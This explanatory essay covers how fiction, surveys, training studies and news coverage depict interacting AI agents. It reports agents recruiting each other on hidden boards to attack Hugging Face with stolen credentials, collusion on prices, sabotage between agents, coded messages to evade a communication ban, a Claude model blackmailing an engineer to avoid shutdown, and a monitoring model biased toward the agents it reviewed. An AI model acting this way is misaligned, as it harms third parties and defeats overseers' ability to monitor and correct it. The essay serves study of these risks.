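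The experiments that Anderson cites had mixed results. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how bad ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. In a small counterexample from a live system, contact between Doug and Mira made both more cautious.

Anderson also expects groups that escape control to develop more ambitious goals, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more. He concedes that the Hugging Face agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test. Their methods escalated from asking for hints to breaking into another company, but that can happen without any change of goal.

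His practical advice is better supported. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another developer, because copies of one model tend to fail together. Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. They did not catch it lying, but it was often biased towards the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

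## How fiction depicts interacting machines and what surveys find about its influence

Many more people have seen films in which machines join forces or go to war with each other than have read the messages that AI agents exchange. These stories may influence what people expect of AI systems. Developers also train language models on text that includes these stories, so the stories may influence the models too.

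### Machines that unite against people

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a company makes robots, artificial workers of living tissue, and sells them worldwide. The robots organise, print leaflets calling on every robot to kill humanity, and leave only one man alive. Shortly before they attack his factory, the company's director thinks of preventing such revolts by having each country make its own robots, with a different colour and language, so that they would hate each other and never unite. The proposal to reduce collusion among pricing programs by keeping them varied uses a milder version of this idea.

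In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic, move on to mathematics their designers can't follow, and then develop their own language. When the governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments restore the link. The computers were built to keep each other in check, but they engage in explicit collusion, combining to take control of their makers.

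The machines in *The Terminator* (1984) hardly interact at all. Skynet, a military computer network, starts a nuclear war and then sends robots to hunt the survivors. The robots carry out one system's orders, so they never have to reach an agreement with each other. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which Britain's national academy of sciences produced with a Cambridge research centre, names the film as one of many retellings of the rebellion in *R.U.R.*

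### Machines that fight each other

The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) is about two rival surveillance systems. The Machine, whose builder has limited what it may do, helps protect individuals, while Samaritan wants to run society. Both act mostly through people who follow their instructions. In one episode they negotiate through human spokespeople and fail to agree. The conflict ends only when one destroys the other.

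In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy from a newer model that Skynet has sent to kill him. The two fight because different sides gave them incompatible orders, whereas the three Claude agents that sabotaged each other all got their orders from Anthropic.

### Machines that cooperate without a war

In the film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his operating system, Samantha, who turns out to be talking to thousands of other people at the same time. The operating systems also work together. A group of them creates an imitation of the dead philosopher Alan Watts, and they write an upgrade that frees them from ordinary computers. Then they all leave. They mean no harm, but their users have no say in the decision and lose companions they had come to depend on.

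Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a society governed by benevolent AIs called Minds. The Royal Society calls the novels the most sustained portrayal of such a government in fiction. In *Excession* (1996), a few Minds secretly arrange for a cruel alien civilisation to attack the Culture, to give the Culture a reason to defeat it. The conspirators believe they are doing good, but they collude to deceive other Minds and start a war in which people die.

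### What experiments record and stories leave out

Some recorded behaviour resembles these plots. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited each other on a hidden message board, which is similar to what Colossus and Guardian do. But the agents were trying to pass a test, a more modest goal than those of film villains.

Well-known fiction has hardly any counterpart to other findings, such as agents matching prices without communicating, conforming to the group, or failing to share facts with it. None of these behaviors required an agent to dislike people or want power.

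In fiction, clashing instructions are usually given to a single machine. In Arthur C. Clarke's *2010* (1982), the computer HAL turns out to have killed its crew because it had orders both to report accurately and to conceal the mission's purpose. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is a rare story about markets. Its software-run companies trade in an economy too complex for unmodified humans to take part in.

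The Royal Society report gives several reasons for the narrow range of plots. Stories need conflict to hold attention. Film and television need bodies to show on screen, so machines tend to take human form. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Two programs that each leave a price at 1.79 are hard to dramatize because they offer neither open conflict nor bodies to film.

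A reader who knew only these stories would probably look for hostility as the sign of danger. Looking for hostility would have been little help with the Gemini pricing agents, which wrote about cooperation in their notes.

### Hopes and fears about AI

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted their themes into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a matching fear. For example, they pair the hope that AI will free people from work with the fear that it will make them redundant, and the hope that AI will give its owners power over others with the fear that it will turn on those owners.

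All eight themes concern what AI does for or to people. *Colossus*, in which two machines conspire, and *The Terminator*, in which a single machine gives all the orders, would both count as stories of AI turning on its owners. The categories therefore can't show how many stories are about machines that cooperate, collude or fight with each other.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online to find out how familiar these themes are, and weighted the answers to represent the British population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read one statement for each theme. They said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, then rated from 1 to 10 how concerned or excited it made them and how likely they thought it was. The table counts the three lowest scores as "concerned" and the three highest as "excited" or "likely". Each hope is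 directly above its matching fear.

| AI might … | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
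| become preferable to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

People were more concerned than excited about six of the eight ideas, including two that the researchers had classed as hopes. Thirty per cent thought computers would probably become more powerful than people, while 16 per cent thought this unlikely. Someone could agree with that statement without expecting a robot uprising, since it does not mention hostility or rebellion. They could be thinking of a chess program, for example.

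None of the survey's eight statements is about AI systems interacting with each other, so it doesn't show how many people expect machines to unite, fight or keep prices high together. It was also conducted before most people had used a chatbot. Researchers could ask people, for instance, whether two shops' pricing programs might keep prices high without anyone telling them to, and whether a program could be trusted to check another program's work.

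### Whether fiction causes the fears

The four best-known ideas in the survey were also the four that most people thought likely. Perhaps people find an idea more plausible after hearing it often, but they may also talk more about ideas they already find plausible. The question about familiarity did not mention fiction, so news and conversation could explain the pattern just as well as fiction could.

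Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their own words. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term they had been asked about, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider this too few to draw conclusions from. The low number also doesn't show that fiction has no influence, because people often don't know where their ideas come from. A quarter of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which fits how films show AI, but they may equally have been thinking of real robots.

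More men (48 per cent) than women (39 per cent) had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys. People with more education and higher incomes were also more likely than others to have heard the idea (47 against 39 per cent), which surprised the researchers because tabloid newspapers give it so much space.

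Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a press release for its report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese comics. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan are much more positive about having an AI as a friend. The comics may have made people friendlier towards robots, but a society that already liked robots would also write friendlier stories about them.

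The Royal Society's report goes further and warns that misleading stories can distort regulation and research funding. It is based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, held in 2017 and 2018, and does not claim to be a systematic review. Its case studies of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change deal with non-fiction. Many of the fears about nuclear power came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so that case provides little evidence of how invented disasters affect public opinion. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the workshops, found that films about AI often deal with control and its loss. Members of the public had raised the same theme in an earlier discussion of machine learning. They may have got the worry from films, or screenwriters may have picked up a worry that was already common.

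An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would show *Colossus* to a randomly chosen half of a group and an unrelated film to the rest, then ask everyone what they expect of AI systems that can talk to each other. They would need to ask again some weeks later, because a film can frighten people for an evening without changing their beliefs. The British survey had no such comparison. Its report recommended research into where people's ideas about AI come from and whether less extreme stories would change them.

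### Models that learn from text about AI

Researchers can test directly whether stories about AI change a language model's behaviour because they can choose the text it is trained on, whereas they can't choose which films people grow up with.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, meaning against its developers' intentions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI. They had added training documents about situations similar to most of these, but generated none for 1,503 held-back situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

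| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| The same, with those documents only at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that training a model on text about AI affects how it answers as an AI. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent in the third row is little evidence of a preference for the misaligned action. Only the models whose late training included text about misbehaving AI chose that action clearly more often than chance.

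The differences partly survived the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one, so dark stories in the training text need not make the finished assistant worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that such examples may make bad behaviour easier to train away later.

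The main experiment did not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and research about AI along with science fiction, and the added documents ranged from textbook chapters to film plots. The models were also far smaller than commercial models, and they only picked an answer without having to carry out the action.

### Tests with stories alone

Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories in which artificial beings behave well. The first added friendly AI systems to classic novels, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The second followed an invented kind of being that always acts on good principles. Both sets did much worse than the targeted documents.

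The researchers point out that the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions, while the stories contained many words about scenery, plot and other characters. In the second set, the results were better than the ordinary model's when the prompt described the model as one of the good beings. But this model had also been trained on text without most discussion of AI, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

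*Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2*, an informal post by someone who produces such stories, describes a collection of 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. The writer calls the results "mildly positive" but has become more pessimistic about training on fiction. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories about them.

In an earlier test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer at a fictional company to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. They found some support for this in a related test, where the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This result is also relevant to the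 objection that models in simulated wars and businesses are merely following a familiar plot.

The researchers then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to a set of other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The best combination of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

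Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction and comparing it with an otherwise identical one. Good stories can improve a model whatever caused its earlier behaviour. Training on more text of other kinds also helped, so part of the gain from the stories may come from the additional training. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas was a more efficient remedy than stories. Training on these conversations cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests from 22 to about 1 per cent.

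The two groups' results are compatible. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories described an AI's reasons and inner state, while the artificial beings in the other stories were often minor characters. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of their stories made the difference.

### Characters that models imitate

A model may also learn from characters that aren't machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on very short stories about human helpers with an odd habit, such as talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. The models then showed such habits in ordinary conversations with users. No assistant would develop this habit by accident, so the stories must have caused it. In another version, the helpers became harmful after somebody insulted them, and the trained models did the same.

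This is the clearest evidence that a model can adopt a character's behavior from a story. However, the researchers wrote the stories for this purpose, formatted them as chats with an assistant, and say the stories don't resemble typical fiction. A single novel among billions of pages of training text may have no such effect. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) studied the novels in the training text of BERT, an older model, and found that they significantly affected how it generates characters. That finding is about the text a model produces, and BERT could not act as an agent.

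*Social Priors* (2026) bears most directly on interacting agents because it examines how descriptions of AI users affect whether models trust and cooperate. Like other research in this line, it gives models new beliefs by training them on invented documents. It found that documents about misaligned AI had a different pattern of effects. Researchers could run a similar test with plots instead of descriptions, training one model on stories like *Colossus*, in which machines conspire, and an otherwise identical model on stories in which machines keep each other honest. They could then have copies of each model set prices or check each other's work, and see whether the first group colluded more often.

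## How news reports present studies and incidents

Far more people read headlines about AI agents than the studies behind them. A headline has room for one finding but seldom for the conditions that produced it, such as what the designers told the agents, which tools they supplied and how many times they repeated the run. When agents interact, the meaning of a finding often depends on these conditions.

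### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook had two chatbots bargain over a few books, hats and balls. The bots valued the items differently, and neither knew the other's values. They first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then practised to get better deals. When both bots kept learning during practice, their messages drifted away from English, because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they let only one bot learn during practice.

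The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) had a dramatic headline, but its text reported that the researchers had tweaked their model. By the end of July, the Independent was describing the tweak as a shutdown, with a headline saying that Facebook's robots were "shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

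The drift was real, and the bots' repeated words may have carried some information. But the bots had no goal that secrecy would have served. A more worrying result in the paper was that the bots sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so they could give it up later as a concession.

### Moltbook

Early reports on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, focused on posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or ask for a private language. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that the network's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. The early reports may have quoted the posts accurately, but they lacked evidence of who wrote them. Wiz's findings don't establish who wrote any particular post either.

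### Anthropic's "turf war"

Journalists can take the word "war" from Anthropic itself, which used the phrase "multiagent turf war" for what happened when three Claude agents had orders to rewrite one program in different languages. The phrase fits how the episodes began with every model, but the newest, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two of the four hours, while dozens with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 remained unresolved. A headline about war also leaves out the contradictory orders that started the conflict.

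A headline about peace would be no better. All the models sabotaged each other first, some with malicious code that copied itself.

Anthropic also influenced which of its results would attract attention. It gave the turf war its own section, with charts and quotations from the agents' reasoning, but covered the pricing game in two short paragraphs, without figures for profits or the number of runs. In that game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board when they didn't. This result is less dramatic than sabotage, but it is relevant because firms already let software set prices.

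### Emergence's first simulation

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported on Emergence World for Fortune. The headline called Claude "the safest" and said Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". That crime count is close to the 183 recorded in the Grok town, but the headline omits Gemini's town, which recorded 683.

Other outlets made the same choice. On a list of press coverage kept by Akkil and colleagues' company, 11 headlines single out Grok as the failure, while Gemini appears only in headlines that name all the models. Grok's town had about as many crimes per day as Gemini's, but it died out, which makes a better story. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, after only two crimes, and no headline on the list singles it out.

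Akkil and colleagues took their figures from one representative run per town and say they make no causal claims about the models. They also report that Claude agents committed no crimes in the town they had to themselves but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. The claim that "Claude was the safest" is therefore misleading as a description of the model, because it is true of only one town. The Spanish newspaper La Razón credited Claude with a "perfect democracy", although Akkil and colleagues had warned that 98 per cent approval looked like rubber-stamping.

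In May the Guardian wrote of a "digital arson spree by 'AI Bonnie and Clyde'". An Italian headline named the pair as Mira and Flora, two agents that had loved each other and set fire to the city. The most striking event in the study is Mira's deciding vote for her own removal, which she described in her diary as preserving "coherence". Neither headline mentions that the designers had supplied a tool for arson.

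The full headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* raises the right question, which is whether agents would do the same in the real world. The article reports the researchers' explanation that the models were inclined to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But Claude's agents had as much time as Gemini's and committed no crimes, so time alone can't be the reason.

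The simulation also appears in an OECD database of incidents. The entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), has a summary written by an AI system and labels the simulation an "incident or hazard", below a notice that the entry does not represent the organisation's official views. Nobody outside the simulation was harmed, so anyone counting such entries to measure real damage would have to exclude this one.

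### The vote to "kill"

In September 2026 Bloomberg published Barkley's article on the company's second simulation under the headline "AI Agents Lied, Stole in Simulated Experiment, Researchers Say", according to the company's press list, *Emergence coverage*. The Indian newspaper Business Standard ran the same article under a headline in which the agents "voted to 'kill' peers". This headline left out "Researchers Say" and used the plural "peers", although in Barkley's text the agents voted to kill one other agent.

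The article doesn't give enough detail to judge how serious the vote was. The Ukrainian report *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* (24tv.ua) places the vote in one of eight worlds. Barkley counts seven, probably because the eighth mixed the models. The rules of the first simulation already let agents vote to remove an agent, so "kill" may be a dramatic word for using a procedure the designers had provided.

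Much of the other bad behaviour followed events that the researchers had staged. In the phishing test, malicious instructions misled a group of ten agents, which leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. The test ended with the simulated central bank on fire. Barkley mentions the phishing attacks but does not connect them to the lying and stealing.

Barkley also reports that agents explored ways to survive deletion when they believed that people might end the experiment. According to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the researchers had planted a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. The agents were therefore responding to a test, and their behavior doesn't show that they would explore ways to survive deletion unprompted.

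The Bulgarian report also states that the agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models and produced 7.86 million words of conversation over about two weeks. A few alarming passages are easy to find in that much text, and nobody can tell whether they were typical without a count of such passages.

In *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, Angelo (2026) covered the same study for Semafor and wrote that agents can "easily" team up to get around restrictions. One episode does fit the word "collude", because the agents cooperated to break a rule. When the researchers forbade Claude agents to communicate with outsiders, the agents stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded messages, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*. But one episode can't support the word "easily", because it doesn't show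 how often such attempts succeed.

### A secret language again

Nine years after the Facebook story, Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) repeated its main theme. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) used similar words, though its summary described "shared slang and obscure phrases". The Guardian's headline described a "surreal" dialect of poetic language and "tech bro jargon", which seems closer to the recorded examples.

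The table combines the model versions listed by Gazzetta.gr with the shares of unintelligible messages that 24tv.ua took from Euronews.

| Model in the town | Messages people could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | about 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | language stayed understandable |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | language stayed understandable |

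The seventh single-model town, run by Grok 4.3, collapsed on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

Headlines about "AI agents" in general omit the large differences between models. The agents' messages even changed in different ways. GPT-5.5 agents shortened theirs and left out grammar, while Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon. However, each model had only one town, so the table can't show whether another run would give the same ranking.

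The percentages also depend on who was reading. A new employee who opened a team's chat after two weeks would not understand many of the messages, even though nobody had tried to hide anything. Some of the agents' terms look like ordinary workplace jargon. OpenAI's agents used "clean null" for a confirmed absence of a signal, and Claude's used "name-first" for accepting responsibility. Mistral's agents used "ledger remembers who" to mean that past actions stay on record. They repeated it almost 5,000 times, and people could still follow the language in their town.

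Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, said that the company doesn't know why the agents communicate this way, but that there is clear evidence they are trying to be less transparent. Obscure wording alone can't show that the agents mean to hide something. The coded messages about outside contact are much better evidence, because the agents changed their wording after a rule forbade what they were doing. The word "secret" therefore describes those messages better than the dialects as a whole.

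### What the coverage omitted about the company

Barkley describes Emergence as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. According to AI Engineer's *Emergence*, the company combines language models with a formally verified control layer, which checks what agents do against set limits. Akkil and colleagues conclude from the first simulation that such "formally verified safety architectures" must become a basic part of autonomous AI. Gazzetta.gr reports a similar recommendation after the second simulation without mentioning that the company works on this technology.

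Readers need to know about the connection, particularly since neither simulation, as described, tested whether a verified control layer would have prevented the crimes.

*Emergence coverage* lists 47 pieces on the first simulation and 42 on the second, compared with 17 on the launch of the company's data product CRAFT. The company chose what to list, so the numbers are only a rough guide. They do suggest that a simulation of a town on fire attracts more attention than a software launch, which would matter to a company that depends on publicity.

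### When coverage was accurate or too mild

Bloomberg attributed the claims in its original headline to the researchers, and Barkley writes that the results "purport to show" how agents behave. A short news item has little room for more caution than this.

The same article understates the real incident. Barkley writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face. The word is fair to OpenAI, which had not intended the attack, but it is misleading about the agents, because the investigators from METR and Redwood found that they generally understood they were going beyond their task. Early reports also understated the scale of the attack, judging by a later headline in which StrictlyVC described it as "much bigger than previously known".

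### What readers take away

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that five newspapers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018, though they were more specific about the risks. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI in Britain dealt with industry products, initiatives or announcements. Coverage of Emergence's simulations fits this pattern, since a company supplied both the event and its interpretation. Both studies are older than today's agents, so they don't show how often current reports exaggerate.

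A misleading headline can affect what people remember and infer from an article even when the article itself is accurate, as Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues found in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). Readers of Business Standard may therefore have come away with the impression of more killing than readers of Bloomberg did, although both read the same article.

Polls measure public feeling about AI better than they identify its causes. From 9 to 15 June 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021 but little changed from 52 per cent in 2023. If the share rose after the summer of 2026, coverage of agents would be only one possible reason, because the heads of AI companies were calling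 for a slowdown at about the same time. Pew's question also doesn't mention interacting agents, so even a large rise would not show what people expect of them.

Researchers could run a more direct test with the two headlines above Barkley's article. They could show each headline to a random half of a group, with the same text below it, and ask everyone how often agents would turn on each other in ordinary use. Any lasting difference in the answers would be due to the headline.

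### Did the incidents prove the alarm right?

In 2026, agents organised on hidden message boards, and hundreds of them attacked a real company. "None of this was unanticipated", Anderson writes of that year's incidents and an earlier espionage campaign. Anderson points to the 2025 warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. Clark says the agents' improvised communication was one of the things that worried him most about both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki message board, because it could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own.

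This is a good reply to anyone who dismissed the whole subject as hype, but a weaker defense of the individual headlines. Facebook's bots were not evidence of a coming conspiracy in 2017, and an attack by different systems nine years later does not change what that experiment found. The warning that Anderson cites came from a research report on how groups could fail, so it can be right even if the shutdown story was wrong.

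On the two message boards, the agents mostly hid where they were talking, and people who found the messages could read them. Headlines about an unintelligible language would have led readers to watch for the wrong sign. Emergence's dialects may still become a practical problem, because a monitor that reads agents' messages is of little use if it can't understand many of them. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much harmful activity such a monitor misses as the agents' language changes.
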